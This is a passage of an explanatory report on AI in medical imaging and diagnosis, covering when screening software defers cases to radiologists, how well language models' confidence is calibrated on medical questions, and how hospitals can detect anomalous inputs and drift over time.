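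PRAIM also gives some idea of what could go wrong if nobody read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations tagged this way in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if no human had read any tagged examination, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15.0% lower. However, cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will only show up over the following two or three years. Many of the extra cancers detected were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive. Radiologists found 1.4 such cases per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without, so some of the additional diagnoses may not have helped the women who received them.

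#### A separate measure of certainty

In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested a design in which an AI reads a mammogram and estimates both the probability of cancer and how uncertain that probability is. When the uncertainty is low, the AI alone decides the case, including whether to recall the patient; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. RSNA, which publishes the journal, describes the results in a press release, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

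The team used 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht. They chose the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half. They compared eight measures of uncertainty, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*. The best measure was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region.

The AI was certain about 38% of the examinations. Its AUROC was 0.96 for these and 0.87 for the rest, so the uncertainty measure separated easier cases from harder ones. The AI and radiologists together would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9.

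RSNA shows two examples in which the AI alone would have missed an invasive cancer, but its uncertainty was high enough to send the mammogram to radiologists. In a third, the AI classified a 52-year-old woman's mammogram as normal with low uncertainty, but she had ductal carcinoma in situ. One of the two radiologists who originally read the mammogram had also called it normal.

The AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so radiologists would review more of these women's exams and save less time on them. The AI would also have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom suggests that women may find the design more acceptable if radiologists review those recalls too, and says a prospective trial should come next.

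### Learning whether the software or the clinician does better

A fixed confidence cut-off doesn't account for how well clinicians do on the cases they receive. Some designs learn this from past cases. Google DeepMind (2023) presented one, CoDoC, which uses records of the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis to learn at which scores the AI is more likely to be right and at which the case should go to the clinician. It doesn't need access to the diagnostic AI's internals.

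On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial products, so the method doesn't help equally with every AI. Google DeepMind describes these settings as hypothetical because the tests used past records and no clinician used CoDoC on patients.

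Accounting for diagnostic uncertainty can greatly change how many cases a system defers. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of this uncertainty to an existing method of learning when to defer. On chest X-rays with possible fluid around the lungs, the new version deferred 36% of patients and the old one 69%. Both had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect).

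*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that grades scarring of the liver. The software was better at recognising early scarring, while radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. A decision model chose between the software and the radiologists, which reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%. Accuracy, measured by the Obuchowski index (a version of AUROC for diseases with several stages), was 0.92 on internal test patients and 0.86 and 0.87 on patients from outside the original data.

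### When the thresholds stop fitting

All these designs rely on thresholds chosen from past data, which may no longer fit once the software is in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports an example from Britain's National Health Service. Researchers first tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms, where its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. These figures are much lower than those in the German simulation, partly because the study followed women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared after screening.

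The researchers then ran the software on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold. This AI deferred no cases, but a similar shift could be more dangerous in a system that defers. If scores at a new site ran lower than in the test data, more women with cancer would fall below the threshold for "normal", and in a fully automated design no radiologist would look at their mammograms. If scores ran higher, the system would send more women without cancer to radiologists or recall them for tests.

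A silent trial of this kind lets a hospital find such a shift before patients depend on the software. The hospital can see the share of cases in each category immediately, while the true diagnoses may take years. If the software tagged 60% of mammograms as normal in the original test but tags 75% as normal at the new site, the hospital has a reason to investigate.

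## Confidence reported by language models

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. None of these is the probability that its diagnosis is right. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* contrasts language models with ordinary classifiers, which give an explicit probability for each class.

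Suppose a doctor describes a 74-year-old woman with a new headache and jaw pain when she chews, and asks a language model for the most likely diagnosis. The model might have a 40% chance of writing "giant cell arteritis" and a 30% chance of writing "temporal arteritis". These are two names for the same disease, an inflammation of the arteries, so the model has a 70% chance of naming it even though neither wording has more than a 40% chance.

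A language model can also name any disease, whereas the skin program in the previous section divided 100% among a fixed set of conditions. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that generative AI products may give different outputs for the same input, and may propose diagnoses for combinations of symptoms and results that never came up during development.

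### Four ways to get a score

Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice exam. Suppose the model's raw scores for A, B, C and D are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Raising e to the power of each score gives 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities of 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. This method needs the model's internal numbers, which companies don't always provide. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) couldn't get them for GPT-5.

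Users can get a stated percentage without such access by asking the model for one. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each model a question, then showed it its own answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. However, the model generates a reply of "90" as it does any other text, rather than calculating it.

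Agreement across repeated samples also gives a confidence score without access to the model's internals. The doctor, or software acting for her, asks the same question in ten separate conversations. If seven answers name giant cell arteritis or temporal arteritis, which are the same disease, the score is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and somebody has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

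Agreement among ten answers tends to be too high if the same answers are used both to choose the diagnosis and to measure its frequency. A model that is evenly split between two diagnoses should score 50%, but the more frequent diagnosis will make up about 62% of ten samples on average. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* by choosing the answer with half of the samples and measuring its frequency in the other half.

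Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, takes account of all the answers rather than only the most frequent one. It groups the samples by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ,

where qₖ is the share of samples in group k. Suppose four answers are "giant cell arteritis", three are "temporal arteritis" and three are "migraine". Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.57. Grouping by meaning leaves seven answers against three, and the entropy falls to 0.88. If the other three answers had named three different diseases, it would be 1.36, although agreement would still be 70%. Sampled answers are enough for this calculation, but the result is not a probability. It can rank cases by uncertainty, while a calibration check would first have to convert it into one.

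As with networks that agree, samples that agree can all be wrong, a limit that Wang and colleagues also point out.

Some evidence suggests that token probabilities work better than stated percentages. In 2025, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two on 2,487 American exam questions. Token probabilities had the lower Brier score for every model, but for GPT-4o, the best of them, the scores were close, at 0.09 and 0.10. The two methods can also give very different results. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right option from exam questions, LLaMA-3's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the token probabilities of this small open model averaged 28%.

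Wang and colleagues compared stated percentages with agreement on open-ended general-knowledge questions, using five commercial models and three question sets. Agreement measured on held-out samples had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 12 of 15 comparisons, but its calibration was still poor. On a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5.4 got 10% right, with an ECE of 0.68 for its stated percentages and 0.45 for agreement. None of the tests was medical, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about diagnostic use.

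### How well stated percentages match accuracy

Boie and colleagues tested each of six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a bank of Indian medical exam questions, with 100 from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
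| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. The ECE figures are averages over specialties with only 100 questions each, so chance inflates them. Even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would get an ECE of about 0.02 or more, and the gap between 0.060 and 0.063 is too small to show a real difference. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is more convincing, because Tahermazandarani and colleagues found a gap in the same direction on 500 questions from the same bank. GPT-4o's stated confidence was 12.5 percentage points above its accuracy, and GPT-5's was 1.9 points below.

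Calibration also varied by subject. The average ECE across models was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that some subjects have more ambiguous answers, but they didn't control for difficulty.

GPT-6 Sol is a newer OpenAI model, with training data up to April 2026. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested it on exam questions, questions about research abstracts and difficult published cases. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on Spanish specialty-exam questions and descriptions of rheumatic disease cases. Both are preprints. In each test, the model chose an answer from a list and wrote a probability for every option. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong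 ones.

| Test of GPT-6 Sol | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MetaMedQA) | 1,373 | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 85.9% |
| Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 500 | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 86.0% |
| Difficult cases (DiagnosisArena) | 915 | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 91.1% |
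| Rheumatology exam, in Spanish | 172 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.016 | – | 100% |
| Rheumatology cases | 52 | 76.9% | 81.4% | 0.074 | 0.872 | 100% |

These results show that the same model can be nearly perfectly calibrated on one set of exam questions and badly overconfident on another. They can't establish whether GPT-6 Sol is better calibrated than GPT-5, because the two models answered different questions. The 52 rheumatology cases are too few for a firm figure. Chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.05 or more with that many cases, so 0.074 is weak evidence of miscalibration. All 23 high-confidence answers were correct, but the 95% interval for accuracy at that confidence level extends down to 86%.

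The models may also have been trained on some of the answers, since the exam questions are public and most of the rheumatology cases come from published case reports.

A model can perform well on average and still be overconfident on one kind of case. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes one model that was usually right and somewhat underconfident. When a case combined moderate signs of Alzheimer's disease with conflicting signs of depression, its accuracy dropped to 44% while its average confidence was 73%. The accuracy figure reflects only four right answers out of nine, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but a failure this narrow would barely change the overall ECE.

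### Models that choose from a list

A recent alternative to asking for text is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Jev takes a case and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. TypeSafe AI trained it specifically to make these probabilities match observed frequencies. Using a list of options solves the problem of many wordings, but someone has to write the list.

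Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol on the MetaMedQA exam questions, with an ECE of 0.063 compared with 0.146. But this didn't let it answer more questions safely. When each model answered only the half or so of the questions it was most confident about, both were right about 94% of the time. GPT-6 Sol made fewer mistakes overall, and its confidence scores ranked its answers well enough to set the doubtful ones aside. Jev did much worse on the difficult cases, where its AUROC was 0.645 and its answers with at least 90% confidence were right only 76% of the time.

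The rheumatology study shows the same change within one specialty. Jev's ECE was 0.030 on the Spanish exam questions and 0.174 on the cases, where it gave its answers an average probability of 66% but got half of them right. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model that returned option probabilities directly, was underconfident by 5 points on the exam questions and overconfident by 7 on the cases. Good calibration on an exam is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on cases, even when both tests offer a list of answers.

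### When the right answer is not there

MetaMedQA explains much of GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence, because 277 of its 1,373 questions have no correct medical answer among the options. The right choice is "None of the above" for 115 of these and "I don't know or cannot answer" for the other 162. The unanswerable questions include 100 about an organ that doesn't exist.

GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162 questions. The rates that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report imply that about 178 of its 237 errors were on the 277 questions without a medical answer. It must have given a confidence of 90% or more for at least 121 of those errors, because only 57 of all its errors had less. The model was bad at recognizing when a question had no medical answer, but it was close to calibrated on the 1,096 ordinary questions, where its accuracy was 94.6% and its average confidence could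 have been at most about 5 points higher.

The prompt can make a large difference to whether a model recognises unanswerable questions. GPT-6 Sol had no warning that some questions might be unanswerable. In an earlier study that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of such questions with a plain prompt and 44% to 52% when the prompt warned about them. A warning is easy to add, but the model still missed about half of these questions with one.

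Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in 500 questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 19.2%. However, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. The newer model therefore looks safer when confident errors are counted, even though it was worse at declining to answer.

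The wording of the "insufficient information" option also matters. The question still contained all the information needed to answer it, and only the correct answer was missing from the choices, so a doctor taking the test might reasonably hesitate to pick that option. The experiment shows that models tend to pick from the choices offered, which isn't quite the same as failing to notice a missing blood test.

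The same study added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to otherwise unchanged questions, and treated the models' steady confidence as a failure. But the warnings were misleading, and accuracy stayed almost the same, so a calibrated model's confidence should have too. A fairer test would be to remove a finding that the diagnosis depends on and check whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

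The rheumatology study included 18 more cases in which the correct diagnosis was not on the list. The models could answer "None of the above", but GPT-6 Sol never did, and GPT-6 Luna did so four times. This matters for any product that asks a model to choose from a doctor's list of possible diagnoses, since the doctor may have missed the right one.

### What instruction tuning and reasoning do

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, often by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base and tuned models on four sets of general questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the level of agreement as the confidence score. Base models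 that answered directly were well calibrated. Tuning with rewards broke this calibration, and so did asking a model to reason step by step before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training penalty, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the text that comes next. Suppose a base model's samples agree 70% of the time on a type of question, but the agreed answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its penalty by giving slightly less probability to every wording of that answer. Training should produce such an easy improvement if the network can predict which answer it will reach before it starts writing. It often can for short factual answers, but it usually can't when the answer depends on a long calculation, so in those cases nothing in training corrects the confidence. The argument also doesn't apply after reward-based tuning,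 which has a different goal. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of the argument and support the rest with experiments.

Switching off GPT-6 Sol's reasoning hardly changed its ECE in the medical tests, which went from 0.146 to 0.145 on the exam questions and from 0.084 to 0.097 on the difficult cases. Both versions were tuned models stating a percentage, so this comparison can't show what happens to a base model's agreement. It does suggest that more reasoning doesn't fix overconfident percentages.

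Further training can also help. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) describes a model trained in stages to attach low, medium or high confidence to a diagnosis. In a test of 50 cases with five runs each, 3.1% of this model's answers were wrong but given with high confidence, compared with 17.4% of a comparison model's. The trained model's high-confidence diagnoses were right 82% of the time, so a doctor would need to know that "high" meant about four in five.

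### From multiple choice to open answers

Models diagnose much more accurately when they can choose from multiple-choice options. On DiagnosisArena, OpenAI's older o1 model got 61.9% of cases right when given four options and 31.1% when it had to name the diagnosis itself. If it had stated 62% confidence in both formats, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy on the multiple-choice cases but exceeded it by 31 points on the free-text ones. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues report that every system's confidence did exceed its accuracy in the original free-text version of the rheumatology test.

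Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) make a related point about accuracy in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, a paper from FDA's research office. They cite a study in which models that did well on multiple-choice questions struggled with simulated clinical encounters.

Irrelevant details can also affect accuracy and confidence. *Calibrated?* (2026) converted exam questions to open-ended ones and inserted the word "homosexual" into the patient's description. Accuracy fell significantly in all three models tested. GPT-5.1 also became less confident, but its Brier score still rose by 5.3%, so the lower confidence didn't make up for the extra errors.

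Open answers also need marking, and researchers often use another language model for this because experts are slow and expensive. Garcia and colleagues warn that such a judge may favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers from the same model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to group answers while also testing GPT-5.4. Any marking error affects the calibration figure, as does any wrong diagnosis in the reference standard.

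### Scoring a list, a report or a conversation

Doctors often want a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A calibration check can treat each entry as a separate prediction. About 30% of all diagnoses listed at 30% should then be correct. The list needs an entry for "something else". Suppose each patient has one disease and a model always gives four diagnoses whose probabilities add up to 100%, but the correct diagnosis is on the list for only 80% of patients. The total of the four probabilities is then 20 percentage points too high on average, however the model divides it among them.

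*DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of models on diagnostic cases with images, uses lists of this form. It takes the squared difference between the probability a model gives its top diagnosis and a score for the quality of that diagnosis. Several models gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses. But a good result on this measure wouldn't establish calibration in the usual sense, because a quality score of 0.6 doesn't represent an event that happens 60% of the time.

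A free-text report contains many claims. If it makes ten statements, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is right is only about 60%. A model that gives a single score of 95% would therefore need to specify whether it applies to each statement or to the whole report. Scoring each statement separately is clearer, but a finding that the model never mentions gets no score. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* describes cases in which answers about radiology reports left out a new blood clot in a vein. To cover such omissions, researchers would have to list the important findings in advance and ask the model for a probability for each.

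In a conversation, the right confidence score changes as information arrives. A model might give pneumonia 60% after hearing about a cough and fever, and 90% after an X-ray, and both could be calibrated. Pooling the scores from every turn would give more weight to patients with long conversations. Scoring only the last turn is also a problem if the model decides when to stop, because a model that stops early on hard cases will look different from one that keeps asking questions. One sensible design is to record the probabilities at fixed points for every patient, and again when the model commits to a diagnosis.

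Deciding whether to ask another question is separate from estimating the probability of each diagnosis. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) measures both those probabilities and the probability that the model will submit an answer now. A model could correctly give the leading diagnosis a 60% probability but submit it when a cheap blood test would settle the matter, and a calibration score would not detect that mistake.

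### Whether to show the number

Boie and colleagues argue for making confidence visible. A stated percentage is easy to read and works with closed products, and a hospital could send cases with low percentages to a human. The results for GPT-6 Sol give this some support, since its AUROC of 0.73 to 0.87 means its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, even where the percentages were too high. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found similarly good separation and a high ECE in open models on general tasks. A hospital could recalibrate such percentages on its own cases.

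This works only if the scores differ. On radiology reports, an older model, GPT-4o mini, rated its confidence 9 out of 10 for 84% of its answers, and no model's confidence had a correlation with accuracy above 0.124. When nearly all the scores are the same, ECE is also hard to estimate at other confidence levels. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) recommends bins with equal numbers of answers in such cases, but no choice of bins can separate answers with the same score.

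The strongest reason not to display a raw percentage is that its meaning depends on the task. When GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence, its answers were right 86% of the time on one set of exam questions and every time on another. A doctor can't tell which set her question resembles, and the number may be high even if the right diagnosis isn't among the options. A tested correction would also need retesting whenever the company changed the model or the hospital changed the prompt. Until someone has tested a correction for the task at hand, it is better to use the score to choose which answers a clinician checks first than to show it to her as a probability.

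## What counts as an anomaly, and how systems detect one

An anomaly is any departure from the conditions under which the manufacturer validated the system. The word covers six different problems, and a confidence score reveals few of them.

| Anomaly | Example | Does a confidence score reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or incomplete input | A patient moves during a head CT, or the last 40 slices never arrive | Sometimes, because a blurred scan may lower the score |
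| Patient outside the intended use | A child has a chest X-ray, and the software is for adults | Not dependably |
| Finding the model never learned | A brain scan shows a stroke, and the software only distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing | Rarely |
| Gradual drift | A hospital replaces its scanners one by one while its patients get older | Not from one score, though the average of many may move |
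| Software or integration fault | A heart-tracing program expects 500 measurements a second and receives 250, so a pulse of 60 looks like 120 | No, if the tracing is otherwise clean |
| Security event | An intruder alters a stored scan to hide a tumour | No, because a skilled attacker can aim for a high score |

Hospitals need to tell these problems apart because the remedies differ. A blurred scan needs repeating, while a radiologist needs to read a child's X-ray without the software. Recalibration may correct the effects of drift, but it would only hide the fault in the heart tracings. The problems can also overlap. In early 2020, no chest X-ray program had been trained to recognize COVID-19, and the disease also changed which patients came to hospital.

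Faults and security events often leave the image looking normal, so detecting them requires evidence from outside the diagnostic model. A hospital can compare the number of scans sent with the number of results returned, and check that each result has the right patient identifier. A digital fingerprint calculated when the scanner produces a file will no longer match that file if someone later changes the image.

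### Checking a single scan

The simplest check uses the information stored with the image. Medical image files usually record the type of scan, the body part, the slice thickness and the patient's age. Before the network runs, software can therefore reject a knee X-ray, a nine-year-old's scan or a head CT with 90 slices instead of 180. But this information can be missing or wrong, and a correctly labelled image can still be unusable.

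Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, in a study led by FDA researchers, found that simple image statistics such as average brightness and contrast were not enough to distinguish chest X-rays from other kinds of medical image (*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, 2024).

More elaborate detectors use the diagnostic network's outputs, or the internal calculations of that network or another one. They reduce each scan to one number and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold. The aim is to find out-of-distribution inputs, which are cases unlike the data used to build and test the system. (Agreement among separately trained models, as in Stanford's monitor for brain bleeds, is another signal of this kind.)

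The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability. Softmax is the name for the calculation in the earlier multiple-choice example, which turns raw scores zₖ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The largest of these probabilities is the network's ordinary confidence in its answer, and the detector raises an alarm when it is low.

Softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores, which may itself be informative. An energy score keeps it:

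E = −ln Σ exp(zₖ).

Suppose the raw scores are 8, 2 and 0 for one scan, and 3, −3 and −5 for another. Each score for the second scan is 5 lower, so both scans get the same maximum probability, 99.7%, but their energies are −8.0 and −3.0. In theory, familiar images tend to produce large raw scores, so the second scan is more suspicious.

A third approach ignores the answer and looks at the features, the hundreds of numbers that an inner layer of the network calculates from the image. The developers run the training images through the network and record the average of each feature (together, μ) and how the features vary with one another (the covariance matrix, S). The Mahalanobis distance of a new scan with features x is then

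D = √( (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance because it accounts for which combinations of features are normal. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A scan with features (2, 2) and another with (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the average by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second scan's is larger because its two values, though unremarkable individually, almost never occur together.

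Reconstruction error needs a separate network, called an autoencoder, that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code. The developers train it on ordinary scans and measure the average squared difference between each pixel xᵢ and its rebuilt version x̂ᵢ:

Error = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

Autoencoders sometimes miss unfamiliar images. Detection relies on the autoencoder rebuilding such images badly, but one that has learned to copy edges and shading in general can also rebuild images unlike those it was trained on. Zamzmi and colleagues instead measured distances between an autoencoder's compressed codes. This method detected 91% of images that weren't chest X-rays, but only 1.4% of CT slices taken from the wrong direction.

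### Why a network can be confident about an unfamiliar image

A network that distinguishes only Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing must divide 100% between those two answers, even for a patient with a stroke.

This alone would allow a 50–50 split. The high confidence arises because a network learns a boundary between the groups in its training data, and its confidence then depends on how far a case lies from that boundary, whether or not any training cases were nearby. Suppose a network's log-odds of disease are twice the value of some feature, which ranged from −2 to 2 in training. The most extreme training case gets a probability of 98.2%. A corrupted scan with a value of 5 gets 99.995%, although no training data support a prediction there. Zamzmi and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of networks built from ReLU units, a very common component whose output grows linearly and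 without limit as its input grows.

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it labelled an instrument in familiar video a "grasper", its average confidence was 79%. On frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which showed instruments it had never been trained on, its average confidence in that label rose to 94%. The network's features for the unfamiliar instruments were close to those for the grasper, apparently because it used that label for instruments that didn't clearly fit another.

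In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz (2023) points out that softmax probabilities can reflect aleatoric uncertainty (an unclear case) but poorly reflect epistemic uncertainty (a gap in the training data).

### How well the detectors work on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. They trained separate networks for cells on tissue slides, instruments in surgical video and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The hardest and most relevant test used images related to the training data but different enough to make the diagnosis unreliable, such as tissue from another type of cancer or a brain with a tumour. The figures below are AUROCs for distinguishing these images from ones like the training data.

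| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The two detectors that rely on the network's outputs did no better than chance on average. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to score unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. This also happened with poor image quality, such as when surgical smoke clouded the view. For smoke, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.32, so a smoky frame got higher confidence than a clear one about two times in three.

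The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because the detector combines distances from several layers of the network, and its developers choose each layer's weight using examples of unfamiliar images. A hospital won't have such examples for a problem nobody has foreseen. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that the detector mostly picks up differences in colour, texture and equipment. It separated tissue from another species, scanned on another machine, almost perfectly, but its performance dropped sharply for a different human tumour type from the same laboratory and scanner. The best detector was therefore weakest on the case a clinician would most like to catch, a new disease on a familiar scanner.

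Results from everyday photographs are a poor guide to choosing a detector for medical images, because output-based detectors tend to do better on photographs and feature-based ones on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer categories, so their features form tighter clusters, but they don't treat this explanation as settled.

### Why most alarms are false

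Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans through a detector, and 1% of them are anomalous. The detector catches 90% of the anomalies and raises false alarms on 5% of the normal scans.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- Share of alarms that are real: 90 / 585 = 15%

At 100 scans a day, somebody would have to check about six alarms daily, five of them false. Most alarms are false because anomalies are rare, just as a flag for a brain bleed is less reliable where bleeds are rare. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only 10 of the 9,415 scans without one are anomalous.

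Zamzmi and colleagues trained a network on adult chest X-rays from one American collection and flagged any image whose features were more than three standard deviations from normal. In the last column, I apply the same calculation to their results, assuming a hospital where 1% of images are unfamiliar.

| Unfamiliar images | Detected | False alarms on familiar images | Share of alarms that are real |
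|---|---|---|---|
| CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | 98.4% | 0.9% | 52% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% | 5% |
| Adult chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 17.4% | 5% |

The detector is useful for catching the wrong type of scan, but it is nearly useless at this threshold for catching scans of children. Checking the patient's recorded age would work better.

#### Setting the threshold

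A hospital can set the false alarm rate without any anomalies to test on. It runs the detector on, say, 1,000 of its own normal scans, sorts the anomaly scores from lowest to highest, and puts the threshold at the 950th score for a rate of 5% or the 990th for 1%. The detection rate is harder to establish because it depends on which anomalies appear, and a rate measured on blurred scans doesn't carry over to rare diseases.

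The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an anomaly than to make an unnecessary check. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% but detection from 90% to 70%. The hospital then gets 70 true alarms and 99 false ones, so 41% of alarms are real. It avoids 396 unnecessary checks but misses 20 more anomalies. The stricter threshold is therefore better only if missing an anomaly is less than about 20 times as bad as an unnecessary check.

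No single threshold suits every anomaly. Missing slices justify stopping the software automatically because that check is almost never wrong, but a large Mahalanobis distance justifies at most a request for a second look. Running many detectors at once also increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks that each have a 5% false alarm rate, 64% of normal scans would trigger at least one.

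### Detecting change over time

Drift is often invisible in a single scan. If a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter, no image will look strange, but the average brightness will have risen. Tests for drift therefore compare a recent batch of scans with a reference batch from when someone last checked the software's accuracy.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of single numbers, such as confidence scores. For every possible score s, it takes the share of each batch that scored s or less, and finds the largest gap:

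D = max |F_reference(s) − F_recent(s)|.

Suppose 80% of the reference scans scored 0.3 or less, but only 68% of recent ones did, and the gap is smaller at every other score. D is then 0.12. With 500 scans in each batch, anything above about 0.086 is significant at the 5% level, so this counts as drift. With 100 scans in each, the limit is about 0.19, so the same gap would not count as drift. With 100,000 in each, a gap of less than one percentage point would be enough.

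Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole sets of features at once. It uses a measure of similarity between two images that is 1 if their features are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference batch + average similarity within the recent batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches.

If the averages within the batches are 0.60 and 0.58, and the average between them is 0.50, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − (2 × 0.50), or 0.18. To test whether this could be chance, the software pools the images, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates, perhaps 999 times. If four of the random splits give 0.18 or more, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005.

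#### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to monitor a process day by day, and hospitals can easily do the same. A basic chart plots a daily figure and raises an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from its normal average. The figure can be the average score, the average feature distance or the share of scans flagged. The share flagged requires only the yes-or-no answer for each scan, so it works with closed products.

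The Siemens software flagged 13.3% of the scans in Würzburg. For a hospital with 100 scans a day and the same rate, the daily band would be

13.3% ± 3 × √(0.133 × 0.867 / 100),

or about 3% to 23%. A fault that raised the rate to 18% would usually stay inside it. Plotting ten days at a time narrows the band to between 10% and 17%, which would probably expose the fault but take ten days to do so. The chart also can't show whether the extra flags are false alarms or extra bleeds.

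A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart finds small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the daily deviations. To detect a rise, it uses

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k),

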